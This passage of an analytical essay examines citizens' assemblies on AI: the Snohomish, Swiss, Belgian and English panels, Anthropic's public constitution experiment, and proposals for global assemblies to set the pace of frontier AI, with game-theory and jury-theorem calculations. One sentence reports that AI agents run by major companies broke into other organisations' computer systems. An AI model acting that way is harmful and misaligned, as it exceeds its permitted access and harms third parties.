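The resulting group closely resembled the world's population. UNA-UK reports that 60% of members came from Asia and 17% from Africa, half were women, and 70% earned $10 a day or less. This is impressive for a group of 100, and hardly any other international body has so many poor members. UNA-UK also says that anyone on earth could be selected, which is much harder to believe. Matching the world on a few traits doesn't prove that each person had an equal chance of selection, and with only 100 members, 60 of them from Asia, the assembly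 had nobody from most of the world's countries.

Language and internet access affect who can take part after the draw. The assembly met online and gave members money, translation and technical support. The later 105-member Global Assembly on Food and Climate also relied on local hosts for translation, according to Global Assemblies. Without this help, most people in the world would have had no realistic chance of a seat. Even with it, a host may struggle to find an interpreter for a language with few speakers, and a member whose connection keeps failing will miss part of the discussion. People Powered's *Evaluation of the Global Assembly* lists logistical difficulties and problems with representation and diversity among the challenges.

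Governments can also stop people from taking part. The hosts' terms of reference say governments have no influence over the process, but a government can forbid an organisation to recruit, block the video calls or frighten people into refusing. Suppose governments ruling a fifth of the world's population did this, and the organisers replaced every point that landed there. People there would have no chance of being selected, and everyone else's chance would rise by 25%. Regional quotas could hide the gap, because people from neighbouring countries would fill the seats. This would be a serious problem for a world assembly on AI, since a government that wanted to develop AI quickly would have a strong reason to keep its citizens out.

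### Equal chances in practice

In a country with good address lists, people have a roughly equal chance of being invited. The average chance of getting a seat is also roughly equal across the groups that have quotas, but individuals' chances differ. The biggest inequality is between people who would accept an invitation and people who wouldn't. If 3% of people would accept, their average chance of a seat is about 33 times what it would be if everyone had an equal chance, and the other 97% have no chance. At that rate, with a yearly world assembly of 1,000 people, a willing person's lifetime odds of getting a seat would be about 1 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 98,000 if everyone had an equal chance.

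Whether this is unfair depends on why people refuse. Someone who would rather go fishing has given up their chance freely, much like a voter who stays at home, but someone who can't find childcare or would lose a shift never really had the chance. Payment and practical help can fix some of this problem. Compulsory service, as on a trial jury, would fix more, but it would fill some seats with people who resent being there.

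Organisers could at least be open about the chances they offer. DemocracyNext's *before the assembly* recommends publishing the selection method. It would be better to publish each volunteer's chance without their name, as the Michigan lottery made possible. This is because two organisers can use the same method with different quotas and give the same person very different odds.

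## What citizens' assemblies on AI have done and what followed

Since 2023, organisers in England, Belgium, French-speaking Switzerland and Snohomish County have brought randomly selected people together to deliberate about AI. None of these groups could make binding decisions, so their influence depended on what people in power did with their recommendations.

| Group | Members | Meeting time | Organiser | What the members could expect |
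|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, England, 2023 | 11 | 4 days | Connected by Data, a campaign group | A presentation event |
| Citizens' panel, Belgium, 2024 | 60 | 3 weekends | Federal foreign ministry | A presentation to policymakers |
| EPFL assembly, French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | 4 days | EPFL, a technical university | Publication and promotion of their report |
| Civic assembly, Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 (40 drawn) | 3 weekends | Civic Genius, a non-profit programme | A reply from the county council |

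### Snohomish County

Snohomish County, part of the Seattle metropolitan area, has over 870,000 residents. According to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), the county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold the assembly. The main supporters were Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat. They suggested AI as the subject partly because of news reports that city employees in the region were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policies.

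Civic Genius mailed 15,000 invitations to random addresses and used software to draw a representative group from the people who replied, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. It also hand-delivered about 250 letters to social services and care providers, hoping to reach people without a permanent address.

Some accounts give the assembly's size as 40 and others as 29. Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* explains the difference: Civic Genius selected 40 people, 32 came on the first day, and 29 took part in the final recommendations. More than a quarter of the people selected didn't finish, although the organisers provided childcare and paid $500 each. New America's figure of "more than 1,000 hours of collective work" also fits the smaller number, since 29 people working for about 40 hours each makes 1,160 hours. For 40 hours, $500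 is about $12.50 an hour, less than Washington State's minimum wage.

The members heard from experts in technology, law and government, then studied a list of AI tools that the county was already using, including Microsoft Copilot, licence plate cameras and Cora, which helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Some members were annoyed that the county had made so many decisions without them, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). Mead admitted to Sanford, in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (2026), that most elected officials, including himself, had hardly any idea how government employees used AI.

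A proposal needed 80% support, or at least 24 of the 29 votes, to become a formal recommendation. Thirty-five proposals passed. One that failed would have had the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments or types of job. It got 79%, or 23 votes if everyone voted, so any one of the six members who didn't vote for it could have made it a formal recommendation by supporting it. That would have changed little, because proposals with between 50% and 80% support still went into the report, labeled "broad support".

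Most of the recommendations restrict the county's use of AI without stopping it. The only unanimous one was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, considering factors such as accuracy and accountability. Seven others got over 95% support, so at most one person didn't support each of them. They included telling residents immediately when they are dealing with an AI system, and having an employee check any automated result that harms a resident. The assembly also wanted a new oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees.

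Participants disagreed about how much risk to accept. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others thought the limit should be closer to 5%. Engineers can measure the error rate, but it is reasonable for residents to decide how many mistakes they should tolerate.

The members had less control over the subject. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to put them in an appendix. Civic Genius wanted to focus on what the county directly controls. This probably made the proposals easier to adopt, but it also meant the organisers decided which of the members' concerns had much chance of influencing policy.

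The Snohomish County Council had agreed in advance to receive and respond to the proposals, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. HeraldNet expected the council to hold public hearings and then explain which proposals it would and wouldn't adopt, and why. Members of the assembly presented their report on 8 July 2026. A few days later, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported that the council had recognised their work.

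The council does not appear to have voted on any of the 35 proposals since then. Mead had said the council probably couldn't adopt all of them, but that he would be disappointed if it just filed them away. Five months is a short time for a county to turn dozens of proposals into rules, so it is too early to call the assembly a failure or, as some of its organisers already do, a model for other places.

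### French-speaking Switzerland

The EPFL AI Center in Lausanne organised its assembly with researchers from the University of Geneva and documented the recruitment unusually well. According to the final report, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses. From these, 734 people answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing and able to attend all four days. Those 177 were 2.5% of the people invited, near the bottom of the usual range.

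The volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the other people who answered. The organisers used a weighted draw to correct for this, with some success:

| | All respondents | Volunteers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44% | 49% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11% | 7% | 8% |

But the respondents had selected themselves too, and nobody knows what the other 90% of those invited thought about AI. The organisers suspect that some didn't reply because they felt they knew too little about it. If so, the assembly probably had too few members who were unfamiliar with AI, and the weighted draw couldn't correct this because it balanced only age, sex, education and politics.

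Snohomish's members answered a question somebody else had written, while the Swiss members chose their own issues. They narrowed eight groups of issues to five, then wrote 20 proposals. Some were fairly specific, such as creating a federal office for AI, taxing companies whose AI causes lasting job losses, and letting authors refuse to have AI systems use their work. Others, such as "Strengthen national and international research", were so general that a government could claim to have adopted them without changing anything.

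Because the members could choose which issues to address, they also proposed more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatres, so that people would keep meeting in person as AI spreads. Few AI experts would have thought of this. It might be a good idea, but a Swiss official responsible for AI policy would have no power to carry it out.

One proposal asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL, the assembly's host, among the possible recipients. An EPFL professor had given the introductory lecture. Members may have supported the proposal without being steered by the university, since the survey had already found that Swiss people trust universities with AI far more than they trust companies. Members also rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Still, a host that didn't stand to benefit from the proposal would have been better.

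No public authority had asked for the assembly's advice or promised to answer it, although two members of the national parliament spoke on the first day. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes the report as a "compass for policymakers", and the organisers plan to look for ways to bring its proposals into later debates. In Switzerland, the members also have an option that most assemblies lack, since anyone who collects 100,000 signatures within 18 months can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment. Collecting them would take far more work than four days of meetings, and being drawn by lot would not make it easier.

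### Panels beside a summit and a new law

In November 2023, the British government held an international AI Safety Summit for political and company leaders. Connected by Data organised the People's Panel on AI to run alongside it. JRF's *Let's give people power over AI* describes how the Sortition Foundation drew 11 people to reflect the country's mix of ages, ethnicities, regions and familiarity with AI. They tried out AI tools, watched the summit on a livestream and attended parts of the AI Fringe, a series of events around the summit.

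The first recommendation of the People's Panel on AI was a global governing body for AI that would involve citizens (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). The panel's eleven members were too few to represent a country well. In a simple draw of that size, a group that made up 9% of the population would have a 35% chance of getting no seat. The panel also had no formal role at the summit, so the governments there had no reason to respond. Connected by Data (2024) later called on the organisers of future summits to include a similar panel, which would at least give its members a place in the programme.

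The Belgian panel was larger and had government backing. Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, and its foreign ministry asked 60 Belgians what direction the EU should take on AI. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU published the panel's report, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, in 2024. It contains nine key messages. The members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and suggested that a tax on robots could help pay for retraining. They also wanted every European to have a right of access to AI, and warned that monopolies were giving a few companies too much power.

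The panel wrote its report after negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. When the members presented their work, one of the main conclusions was that there was "still some distance" between citizens' concerns and the law, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*. A panel that had met a year earlier could have tried to reduce that distance.

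The members seem to have known they might be ignored. They wrote that they had done their part and now expected decision-makers to do theirs. They were also surprised by how little interest the Belgian media had shown. AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BEEU final event* reports that a vice-president of the European Commission spoke about the need for transparent places to discuss AI. However, it is hard to identify any policy that changed because of the panel.

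Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the panel's meetings, consider it an example of "citizenwashing", in which an authority appears to involve the public without seriously considering what people tell it. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they argue that the panel's conclusions largely matched existing EU policy, which technology companies had already lobbied to shape, and that the panel built support for that policy.

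This criticism is only partly convincing. The panel did want the EU to invest in AI, as the EU already planned to do. But it also proposed a tax on robots and warned about monopolies, which the largest technology companies are unlikely to have requested. Petit and Oleart also accept that citizens agreeing with current policy is not a problem in itself. The bigger problem is that the EU's policy would probably have been the same even if the panel had disagreed with all of it.

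### Public input that reached a model

People can also influence AI through how a company trains its models, without going through a government. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. A survey company recruited them to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements on a website and could add their own, but they didn't hear from experts or discuss the statements with one another, so this was not a citizens' assembly.

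The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, kept those with broad support across groups with different opinions, and turned them into a "constitution", a written set of principles for training a model. According to *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), a model trained this way first learns from answers revised to fit the constitution, then from feedback based on the constitution, which replaces human ratings.

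About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias, such as stereotyping people by age or disability.

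In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better. It did in this case, but Anthropic's staff could have written the same principles themselves. So the experiment is good evidence that a company can train a capable model on the public's principles, but weaker evidence that it needs the public to come up with them.

The experiment also led Anthropic to add a single principle from the public's list to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, released in 2024. The principle encourages respect for the rights of disabled people. Although the participants had spent far less time on the experiment than the members of any assembly spent on theirs, the principle went into a product that millions of people used. However, Anthropic's researchers decided which principle to use, and nobody could have made them use any.

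Anthropic did not repeat the exercise for the new constitution it published in January 2026. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model itself and a handful of outside experts. In 2025, the company had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, but these were existing customers, and the interviews gave them no say over the text.

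OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme was also an experiment in gathering opinions. In 2023 the company selected ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to develop ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. It said at the start that the results would not be binding. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported. She makes the same complaint about Meta's online Community Forums.

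### How much France adopted

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is a useful benchmark because its members received a much stronger promise than anyone on an AI panel. President Macron asked 150 randomly selected people how France could fairly cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. He promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. Petit and Oleart note that Missions Publiques, the consultancy behind the Belgian panel, also organised the convention.

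The convention finished in June 2020 with 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a speed limit of 110 km/h on motorways. In March 2021, the environmental news site Reporterre went through the whole list and judged what the government had done with it:

| Outcome | Share of the 149 proposals |
|---|---|
| Adopted as written | 10% |
| Changed or weakened | 37% |
| Dropped | 53% |

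The rule on domestic flights is a typical example of a weakened proposal. The convention wanted to ban flights on routes a train could cover in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. The government also dropped a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution because the two chambers of parliament couldn't agree on the wording.

Reporterre was probably a strict judge, and it made its count before parliament passed the main climate law in July 2021. The government's figures were much more favourable because they included proposals it had only partly carried out. The members' view was closer to Reporterre's. When they met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

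The promise to use no filter was therefore broken repeatedly. Still, France adopted about 15 of the 149 proposals (10%) as national measures, and weaker versions of dozens more. No randomly selected group has had nearly as much effect on AI policy.

### Substantial influence or only a hearing

Beltoft and colleagues use a ladder of participation that the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. On the lowest rungs, officials stage participation to justify decisions they have already made. On the middle rungs, they inform or consult people but don't have to act on the answers. Citizens share power or hold it themselves only on the top rungs. The Swiss and English groups weren't official consultations, because no authority had asked for their views. The Belgian panel belongs in the middle at best. Snohomish's assembly is slightly higher, because the council promised a reply.

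This matters for the value of the draw. With a binding assembly, each of *N* people has a 1/*N* chance of casting the decisive vote if every level of support is equally likely. An advisory assembly gives them a smaller chance:

$$\frac{c}{N}$$

Here *c* is the chance that the authority's decision depends on what the assembly recommends. If *c* is 10%, the draw gives people a tenth of the influence they would have if the assembly's decision were binding.

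The share of proposals that an authority adopts can be much higher than *c*, because the authority might have adopted some of them anyway. Suppose the Snohomish council adopts 20 of the 35 recommendations but would have passed 15 of those without the assembly. The adoption rate is 57%, but the assembly changed only five decisions, or 14%. If Petit and Oleart are right that the Belgian panel mostly repeated existing policy, *c* was close to zero for that panel, no matter how many of its messages the EU eventually follows.

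Assembly members can have some influence that this formula leaves out. Snohomish's assembly taught at least one council member how little he knew about the county's AI tools, and its report gives residents specific demands to raise at the next election. An assembly member who persuades an official in conversation may achieve more than the written recommendations. But people can influence officials in these ways without being selected by lottery, for example by joining a campaign group.

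So far, people drawn for assemblies on AI have been heard but have had very little demonstrable influence. The experience of the French convention suggests that this is partly due to weak promises and bad timing. Its members, by contrast, advised a president who had committed himself in advance and whose main climate law was still unwritten. Snohomish's assembly has the best chance of doing better, because the county council controls most of what members asked it to change. The proposed oversight board would be a good test of the assembly's influence, since the council would have to create a new body that could criticise the county's own use of AI.

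## Proposals to give randomly selected bodies a role in governing frontier AI

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that the companies may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down first, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for an immediate one.

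During 2026, AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organisations' computer systems. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, called for models to improve more slowly and promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

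The employees' statement leaves open who should decide the pace. Several writers and organisations propose giving randomly selected people a role in that decision or in other decisions about advanced AI.

| Proposal | Members drawn from | Their task | Who would have to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global assembly on the pace of AI | The whole world | Set the pace and reassure each side about the others | Nobody, unless companies and governments agree to |
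| Three-tier constitution | Every country, then the whole world | Write principles for AI | Nobody, but refusing would have a price |
| Citizens' Track | Local communities and the whole world | Advise UN meetings | Nobody |
| Standing UK assembly | The United Kingdom | Advise the government | Nobody |
| Juries by topic | Not specified | Oversee advanced AI | Not specified |

### The race as a stag hunt

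Landemore and Tang propose that a citizens' assembly set the pace of frontier AI. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and governments. They describe two linked races, one among American companies and one between the American and Chinese governments. The companies and American officials justify the first race by saying that China will win if they slow down. In the second, each government fears that restraint would give the other an advantage.

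Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people see them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing confidence in the others. Here the stag is a shared slowdown and the hare is a temporary lead.

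Some invented payoffs show how much confidence a company needs:

| Your payoff | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 2 |

If a company's rival slows down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* to the company on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. A company that is 60% confident its rival will slow down should therefore race, although both would be better off if both slowed down. Coordinating a slowdown is harder with more rivals. If any one of five rivals can ruin the slowdown, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five do is 59%.

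The argument depends heavily on what a lead is worth. If it is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Trump's remark suggests that he values a lead this highly, though leaders also say such things to bargain. Landemore and Tang reply that a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. This is convincing only to someone who thinks that racing carries a substantial risk of catastrophe. So the stag hunt seems to fit the company leaders, who say they are worried, better than the American government. Even for the companies the evidence is limited, since they give up very little by calling for a slowdown.

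### What an assembly would add to inspections

Landemore and Tang think that each side needs verification and a witness that everyone finds credible before it can trust the others. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could provide some verification, but they would apply the companies' own risk thresholds, which is unlikely to reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government.

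How good would the verification have to be? Suppose you start out 50% confident that your rival is slowing down. Inspectors always clear an honest rival and catch a cheating one with probability *d*. If they find nothing, your confidence rises to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5(1-d)} = \frac{1}{2-d}$$

With the payoffs in the table, you need to be more than two-thirds confident, so the inspectors have to catch more than half of all cheats. If they catch 90%, a clean report makes you 91% confident.

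Fast inspections could work even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that a lead is worth 5, a shared slowdown is worth 4, and racing is worth 2. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat early enough to prevent a lead, after which everyone goes back to racing. Cheating is then worth 5 − 3*d* on average, which is less than the shared slowdown if *d* is more than one-third. So the proposal could still work if Landemore and Tang are wrong about the stag hunt, but only if inspectors can find violations before the cheat gets far ahead.

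Both calculations depend on the inspectors. Randomly selected people can't find a secret training run in an undeclared data centre, and they wouldn't learn of one from evaluators who see only what a company chooses to show them. The employees' statement says that the world currently lacks the technical tools to pace progress across the frontier. Until those tools exist, an assembly would have little reliable evidence to vouch for.

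Once the tools exist, an assembly could usefully make some of the judgments that companies now make, such as which risks justify slowing down and how much evidence is enough to establish a violation. A company would probably rather have 1,000 randomly selected people set these thresholds than have its main competitor do it.

Governments might be harder to persuade. An assembly of 1,000 that matched the world's adult population would have about 190 members from China and 45 from the United States. American officials would worry that Beijing could put pressure on the 190. Chinese officials might distrust an assembly that Western academics helped design. Both governments might more readily accept inspectors they appointed jointly, but those inspectors would answer to the two governments with the strongest reasons to race.

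Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, compares the companies' promises with early efforts to protect the ozone layer. Investors made managers switch refrigerants only after the Montreal Protocol had set a deadline. The comparison is a good argument for shared rules, but it isn't evidence that a slowdown would need a citizens' assembly, because governments negotiated the protocol without one.

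A democratic government might follow an assembly's recommendations because its own voters agree with them. In five American polls that Hendrix collected, between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An assembly could turn this general wish into specific terms, which politicians might find harder to dismiss than a poll. But the Trump administration has so far resisted a slowdown despite these polls, and the Chinese government doesn't have to win competitive elections.

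The terms would also be more complicated than a single speed limit. In a September interview with a Japanese broadcaster, summarized in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang said that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, and that computing power intended for systems nobody understands should go to these uses instead. Somebody would have to decide which systems count as safe, and every company would want its own products to qualify.

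New models also arrive faster than an assembly can meet. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly set limits in advance, so that officials can act quickly within them during an emergency. Assemblies could also review afterwards whether the officials had acted legitimately.

The assembly could only give advice unless the companies and governments had agreed beforehand to accept its decisions. With such an agreement, its members would have more influence over AI than almost anyone else, though only one adult in 5.9 million would get one of the 1,000 seats.

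### A constitution in three tiers

Landemore had published a different plan a month earlier, in August 2026. It aims to produce a global constitution for AI, a statement of what people want AI to do and what it should never do. Landemore would ideally start with in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, but fears there isn't enough time. The plan therefore begins with the fastest method and adds slower ones if time allows:

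1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from AI and who should govern it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach around a billion people a month, so this could produce a draft within months, including a breakdown of where regions disagree.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, if possible combined with referendums. A global citizens' assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

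The first tier is closer to a mass vote than to a lottery. If 500 million people took part, each would contribute one answer in 500 million. The models that summarised the answers could also distort them. The second tier would give fewer people a larger role. Meta tried something similar in 2022, when nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. If organisers drew that many adults at random from the whole world, each would have about a 1 in 900,000 chance of taking part.

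The third tier would improve most people's odds but make them very unequal. If each of the 193 UN member states held one assembly of 100 people, the average adult would have about a 1 in 300,000 chance of a seat. The chance would be roughly 1 in 3,000 in Iceland and about 1 in 10 million in India. Larger countries could hold more assemblies to narrow the gap, but India would need over 3,000 to match Iceland.

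The main drawback of this order is that the citizens' assemblies come last. If AI develops as quickly as Landemore fears, the chatbot consultation might produce the only text, and the global assembly might never meet. Landemore accepts that the first draft might be unrepresentative and therefore have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and that later generations corrected this. Such corrections often took more than a century, which offers little reassurance if the reason for rushing is that AI might transform the world within a few years.

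The finished constitution would have about as much legal force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it, and anyone who ignored it would damage their reputation. Landemore admits that many governments violate the declaration daily. Under the plan, those who refused to take part would also lose practical benefits, such as access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips and computing power.

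These penalties would work best against countries that depend on others for chips. It is hard to see who could withhold chips from the United States, where Nvidia designs many of the best ones, or computing power from the companies that already own most of it. The plan would therefore put the least pressure on those with the most control over frontier AI. Members of the global assembly would have substantial influence over the constitution's wording, but probably much less over what AI companies do.

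Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas had earlier suggested that a worldwide citizens' assembly could replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board. This would have given assembly members more power, because a board can dismiss the chief executive and so change what a company does without waiting for a treaty. But OpenAI would have to agree to the arrangement, and a slowdown at one company might just help its rivals.

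### A citizens' track at the United Nations

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 2,000 people attended, according to *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026). *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies and colleagues, 2026) calls for future meetings to include the public.

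The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) lists the proposal's three parts as engagement from the top, community assemblies from below, and "docking points" to connect them. A docking point is a fixed opportunity for an assembly's conclusions to enter the official discussion. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) gives the examples of input before the organisers write the agenda and slots in the main programme. The organisers would also have to track how public input had affected the discussion and tell the participants. This would at least make it harder to quietly ignore an assembly, as seems to have happened to the Belgian panel.

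In the long run, Davies also wants a transnational assembly on AI. Its model would be the Global Assembly on Food and Climate, which was linked to the COP30 climate summit and gave its members more than 40 hours of learning. A similar body of 100 people would give each adult a 1 in 59 million chance of a seat. If it drew new members every year for 60 years, each adult's lifetime chance would be about 1 in a million.

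Far more people could join a community assembly. In September 2026 the campaign was still designing a toolkit for these assemblies, with workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington, according to Citizens' Track on AI. But a community assembly doesn't have to choose its members by lot. If organisers invite whoever is interested, people no longer have an equal chance of being selected, and the group will probably be unusually keen on AI or unusually worried about it.

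Members at either level would only advise the Dialogue, a forum that can't make laws. If there is a 20% chance that their recommendation changes the Dialogue's conclusion, and a 20% chance that this conclusion changes a government's decision, the recommendation has only a 4% chance of changing the decision. Both 20% figures are guesses, but any extra step between an assembly and the people in charge will reduce the assembly's influence.

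An exercise in British schools was tied much more directly to a decision. In 2025 the Department for Education commissioned discussions in which more than 1,000 students gave their views on generative AI over six weeks. Davies reports that these led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. The students weren't a random sample, so this isn't evidence for sortition, but it does suggest that people have more influence when the authority that asks for their views can also act on them.

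Using assemblies that already exist would save the cost of recruiting new members. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes several designs for global deliberation, one of which is an expert group with money to commission work from other bodies. The group could, for example, pay a standing climate assembly to study the environmental effects of AI, though the experts would choose the questions.

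### Standing assemblies and juries

The British government could set up a randomly selected body on AI without waiting for an international agreement. A June 2026 report from the University of Edinburgh recommends a permanent, properly funded UK citizens' assembly on AI and society with a continuing role in decisions. According to the university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, the idea came from a one-day meeting of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The university also cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

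The United Kingdom has roughly 55 million adults. If the assembly took 100 new members each year, each adult would have a 1 in 550,000 chance of a seat in a given year, and about a 1 in 9,000 chance over 60 years. That is around 100 times the lifetime chance of a seat in a world assembly of the same size.

A permanent body could also check what the government had done with its earlier recommendations, whereas the Belgian panel finished its work and depended on others to follow up. However, the British assembly would only make recommendations, and the government can act on some subjects much more easily than on others. The government runs the health service and can decide how hospitals use AI. It could also regulate research at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, but Google could move some of that work abroad, and most other frontier developers are based in the United States or China.

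In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Vergne proposes separate juries that would work in parallel on safety, economic change, rights, and resources shared by the whole world. Another jury would settle conflicts between them, and a public record would include every hearing, vote and expert briefing. Jurors could use AI models to translate evidence and look for counter-arguments. Vergne thinks the juries could keep up with AI because they could meet again at short notice.

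Splitting up the work would let each jury learn more about its own subject. But many decisions about frontier AI involve all four subjects at once. A pause in development might reduce the risk of an accident, delay medical treatments and save some people's jobs. The safety and economic juries could easily disagree about it, and the jury that settles conflicts would then make the decision with less time to study the evidence than either of the others had.

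Vergne is also too optimistic about how many of an assembly's proposals governments adopt. Vergne writes that more than 60% of the French climate convention's 149 proposals are now part of policy. Reporterre's earlier count was only 47%, even including proposals the government had changed or weakened, so a figure above 60% almost certainly includes many of those too. Vergne wants assemblies to be "sovereign" over AI, which would require much more power than the French convention had, but doesn't explain who would give them that power or what would happen if an AI company refused to comply.

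## Whether randomly selected people can judge questions about AI

Most of these proposals would ask people without technical training to judge questions that divide AI researchers. Voters already do this, usually with little preparation. Landa and Pevnick point out that a single citizen's view is very unlikely to decide anything, so citizens have little incentive to study the issues, and groups with enough money to spread their message can easily influence them.

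### What a member gains by studying

In the earlier example, an AI policy was worth €50 to the average adult, or €295 billion in total. Suppose that 40 hours of study would make a person 10 percentage points more likely to choose the better policy, and that every level of support is equally likely.

| | Voter among 5.9 billion | Member of an assembly of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of casting the decisive vote | 1 in 5.9 billion | 1 in 1,001 |
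| Expected benefit of studying, for everyone | €5 | €29 million |
| Expected benefit of studying, for the person who studies | practically nothing | half a cent |

A member who cares even slightly about other people has a strong reason to study. This holds even if the assembly only gives advice and has a 10% chance of changing the decision, because the expected benefit is then €2.9 million. A purely selfish member has hardly more reason to study than a voter does. Paying members helps, but assemblies usually pay them for attending rather than for learning. Having to defend an opinion in front of seven other people at a table probably motivates selfish members more than the payment does.

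Under lottery voting, people have as little reason to study as they do in a mass vote.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose that a yes-or-no question has a right answer, and that each of *n* voters (an odd number) independently has a chance *p* of getting it right. The chance that the majority is right is

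$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 100% if each voter's chance of being right, *p*, is above one-half, and falls towards zero if *p* is below one-half. With three voters who are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

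| Number of voters | Each right 45% of the time | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| 11 | 37% | 63% | 75% |
| 101 | 16% | 84% | 98% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | 99.9% | practically 100% |

Lottery voting stays in the top row however many people vote. The theorem also favours a mass vote over an assembly if both groups are equally well informed. The case for an assembly is that learning could raise *p*. If people are right 49% of the time without a briefing, a vote of billions will almost certainly give the wrong answer, while a majority of 101 assembly members who reach 55% after a briefing will be right 84% of the time.

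But members who read the same briefing can be misled by the same mistakes, so their votes aren't independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the briefing is misleading. Each member is right 60% of the time after a good briefing and 40% of the time after a misleading one, which averages to 56%. If their errors were independent, a majority of 1,001 members would be right more than 99.9% of the time. With the shared briefing, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding members doesn't help.

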